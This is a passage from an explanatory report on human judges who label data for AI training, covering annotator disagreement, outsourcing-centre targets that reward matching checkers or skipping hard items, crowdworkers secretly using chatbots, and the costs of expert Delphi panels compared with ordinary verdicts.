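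The judges agreed most on two kinds of reply that the researchers had added as checks: random replies and rewordings of the writer's own. So they could recognise clear cases, and much of the disagreement probably came from replies that were neither obviously good nor obviously bad. In the pilots, people had also found it hard to say which of two reasonable replies was *more* reasonable, so the researchers asked a yes-or-no question instead. Judges often have to make this kind of comparison in AI training.

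The kappa of 0.33 shows that professionals can disagree a great deal despite careful hiring, paid pilots and what Subasic and colleagues call a professional market rate. It does not show that they are worse judges than the contractors of 2020, who had a different task and scale, or that they are better than crowdworkers, because no crowdworkers rated the same replies.

### How research teams choose annotators

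Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers in North America about their labelling projects in late 2025. All ten had labelled data themselves, and nine had also managed other annotators. Their projects involved education, law and general machine learning, so their experience may differ from that of a large AI company. All ten had struggled to decide whether to use experts, crowdworkers, AI or some combination, which Harvey and colleagues describe as by far the biggest decision in managing annotators.

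The interviewees regarded experts as the best choice, but seven of the ten said limits such as cost and time kept them from using experts regularly. Two said AI annotators made fewer mistakes than people, but that the AI mistakes were harder to explain. A manager who knows people tire late in the day can check the afternoon's work more closely, but errors with no obvious cause give the manager little indication of where to look.

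Seven of the ten interviewees measured agreement between annotators, and four pointed out that high agreement doesn't mean the labels are right. They still tried to achieve it, because reviewers and other outsiders expect it. Trying to raise agreement can affect the labels. One interviewee had studied how lawyers use gender stereotypes in trials. Her team found it hard to decide whether an insinuation made three times in an interrupted exchange should count once or three times. Counting longer passages as one item improved agreement, but the team could no longer measure repetition, which may matter to a jury.

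Harvey and colleagues also recommend giving a judge the same item again some time later. A judge who contradicts their earlier verdict may have been careless or may now understand the task differently. If two judges each repeat their own verdicts but disagree with each other, they probably have different standards. Developers rarely seem to run this test. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Abercrombie and others, which found that just 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported one.

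Papers often leave out more basic information too. Geiger and colleagues examined 74 papers whose authors had collected new human labels to train programs that classify Twitter posts. Only 11 (15%) reported training the annotators, and 18 did not say who the annotators were. None of the 11 papers that used crowdworkers reported what it paid them. The true share that trained annotators is probably higher than 15%, since some papers may not mention training and the survey counted it only if annotators received feedback or could discuss the task. The survey is also several years old and covers a narrow kind of research, so it can't show how AI companies train judges today.

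### Targets that penalise dissent

*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes annotation from the annotators' side. Chandhiramowuli spent 160 hours observing two outsourcing centres in India during four week-long visits in 2022. She talked with 30 annotators and 15 team leads and managers as they worked, and recorded longer interviews with nine senior staff. The annotators matched products for price comparisons, checked maps and verified what customers had taken from shops without tills. They did not compare chatbot answers, but a labelling firm could set targets similar to these centres' for that work.

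Team leads tracked hourly output. One told annotators they could leave for lunch only if they had completed at least 25 items an hour. On a mapping project, the team tested the work and found that 50 items an hour, or 72 seconds each, was realistic. The client wanted 60 to 70, or 51 to 60 seconds each. Managers complained that such tests ignored fatigue, because a pace that people can manage for an hour may be impossible to keep up for weeks.

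Whenever a checker changed a verdict, the centre recorded the original as the annotator's error. These errors lowered the annotator's accuracy rate, which counted towards a performance score along with a "goodwill" rating for qualities such as compliance. Suppose a checker is wrong on 10 of 100 items. An annotator who gets all 100 right will have a recorded accuracy of 90%, while one who predicts all the checker's verdicts will have 100%. If the centre rewards high scores, it teaches annotators to give the verdict they expect from the checker, even when they think it is wrong.

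Annotators could also protect their scores by skipping hard items. One, called Teju in the study, could not tell whether a product was a film or a video game. Several colleagues looked and were also unsure, and one advised her to skip it because a drop in accuracy would mean a meeting and a lecture. If annotators are right on 95% of clear items and 60% of ambiguous ones, and a fifth of the items are ambiguous, overall accuracy is 88%. Skipping every ambiguous item raises it to 95%, but the client then learns nothing about the cases where human judgement would be most useful.

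The records also left out useful teamwork. Annotators often turned their screens towards a neighbour to ask for a second opinion. In one case, three children shopping with an adult kept putting things in the basket, so several annotators each followed one child on video and then agreed on the final bill. The centre's system credited each verdict to a single annotator. A developer who treated verdicts from such a centre as independent would overestimate how much information they contained.

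Harvey and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which managers often treated all labels with low agreement as mistakes, rejected the work of many annotators and did not pay them. Replacing the annotators would not have solved the problem if the instructions were vague or the item lacked necessary information.

### Judges who use AI tools

Two of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had struggled to stop crowdworkers from using AI models to do the work. Ten interviews are too few to show how common this is. But a judge who has to give a verdict every minute has an obvious reason to ask a chatbot, and the employer may not be able to tell.

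Harvey and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of labelling problem, because a verdict can look sensible and still come from the wrong source. A developer who wants to know which answer people prefer cannot learn that from an AI model's guess, however well written the reasons are.

Copied verdicts can also raise agreement within a panel while making its majority vote less accurate. Suppose nine judges are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent. Any two will agree on about 62.5% of comparisons, and a majority vote will be right about 95% of the time. Now suppose four of the nine copy the same chatbot, which is also right 75% of the time. Average agreement rises to about 69%, but the majority is right only 81% of the time, because the four always vote together. The copiers agree with the rest of the panel more often than the honest judges do (77% compared with 62.5%),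 so a manager who keeps the judges with the highest agreement will keep the copiers.

A developer could look for copying by including items that popular chatbots get wrong and checking whether some judges repeatedly make the same mistakes. The items would need regular updates as the chatbots improve. Giving judges enough time would also help. So would openly providing an AI assistant and recording its answers, so that the developer at least knows which verdicts it may have influenced.

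### What a careful verdict costs

At the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid their judges, a five-minute verdict costs about $2.90. If seven experts each earn $100 an hour and spend ten minutes on each of three Delphi rounds, they work three and a half hours in total, and their verdict on a single item costs $350, about 120 times as much. The last column shows how many items a developer could judge for $500,000, roughly the price of the smaller data contract in Lambert's example, if all the money went on wages.

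| Procedure | Cost per item | Items for $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, five minutes | $2.92 | 171,000 |
| Three judges, five minutes each | $8.75 | 57,000 |
| Seven experts, one ten-minute round | $117 | 4,300 |
| Seven experts, three rounds | $350 | 1,400 |

The real costs are higher because the labelling firm takes a share, somebody has to run the rounds, and the developer may discard some of the verdicts. If the developer discards a quarter of the ordinary verdicts, each usable one costs $3.89.

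Few developers could pay, or would need to pay, $350 for every training comparison. If ordinary judges' errors are mostly random, 120 of their verdicts on different comparisons will usually improve a reward model more than one excellent verdict. A panel can correct an error that ordinary judges share only if some of its members don't make it.

Delphi panels are easiest to afford for written grading rules, because each rule can be reused. A rule approved by a full panel costs about a third of a cent per output if a developer applies it to 100,000 outputs. HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025, also reuses expert judgement. Physicians wrote the criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and an AI model can apply those criteria to any number of new answers.

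Reusing a test set also spreads its cost. A panel would charge $175,000 to judge 500 items, but if the developer used them to compare 20 versions of a model, each item would cost $17.50 per version. The developer would have to keep the items out of the training data, or a high score might mean only that the model had been trained on the answers.

An audit of an automated grader can be cheaper still, because the panel does not have to see every output. Suppose one expert spends ten minutes on each of 200 outputs, which costs about $3,300, and disagrees with the grader on 30 of them. Sending those 30 to the full panel costs another $10,500. The panel should also see some outputs on which the expert and the grader agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. Adding 20 of these would bring the total to about $20,800, compared with $70,000 for sending all 200 to the panel.

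A panel may be too slow even when the developer can afford it, because each round lasts until the slowest member replies. By the time seven specialists agree about an answer, the developer may have moved on to a model that no longer writes answers like it. But a rule that every answer about an appeal must give the correct deadline will still apply to the new model.
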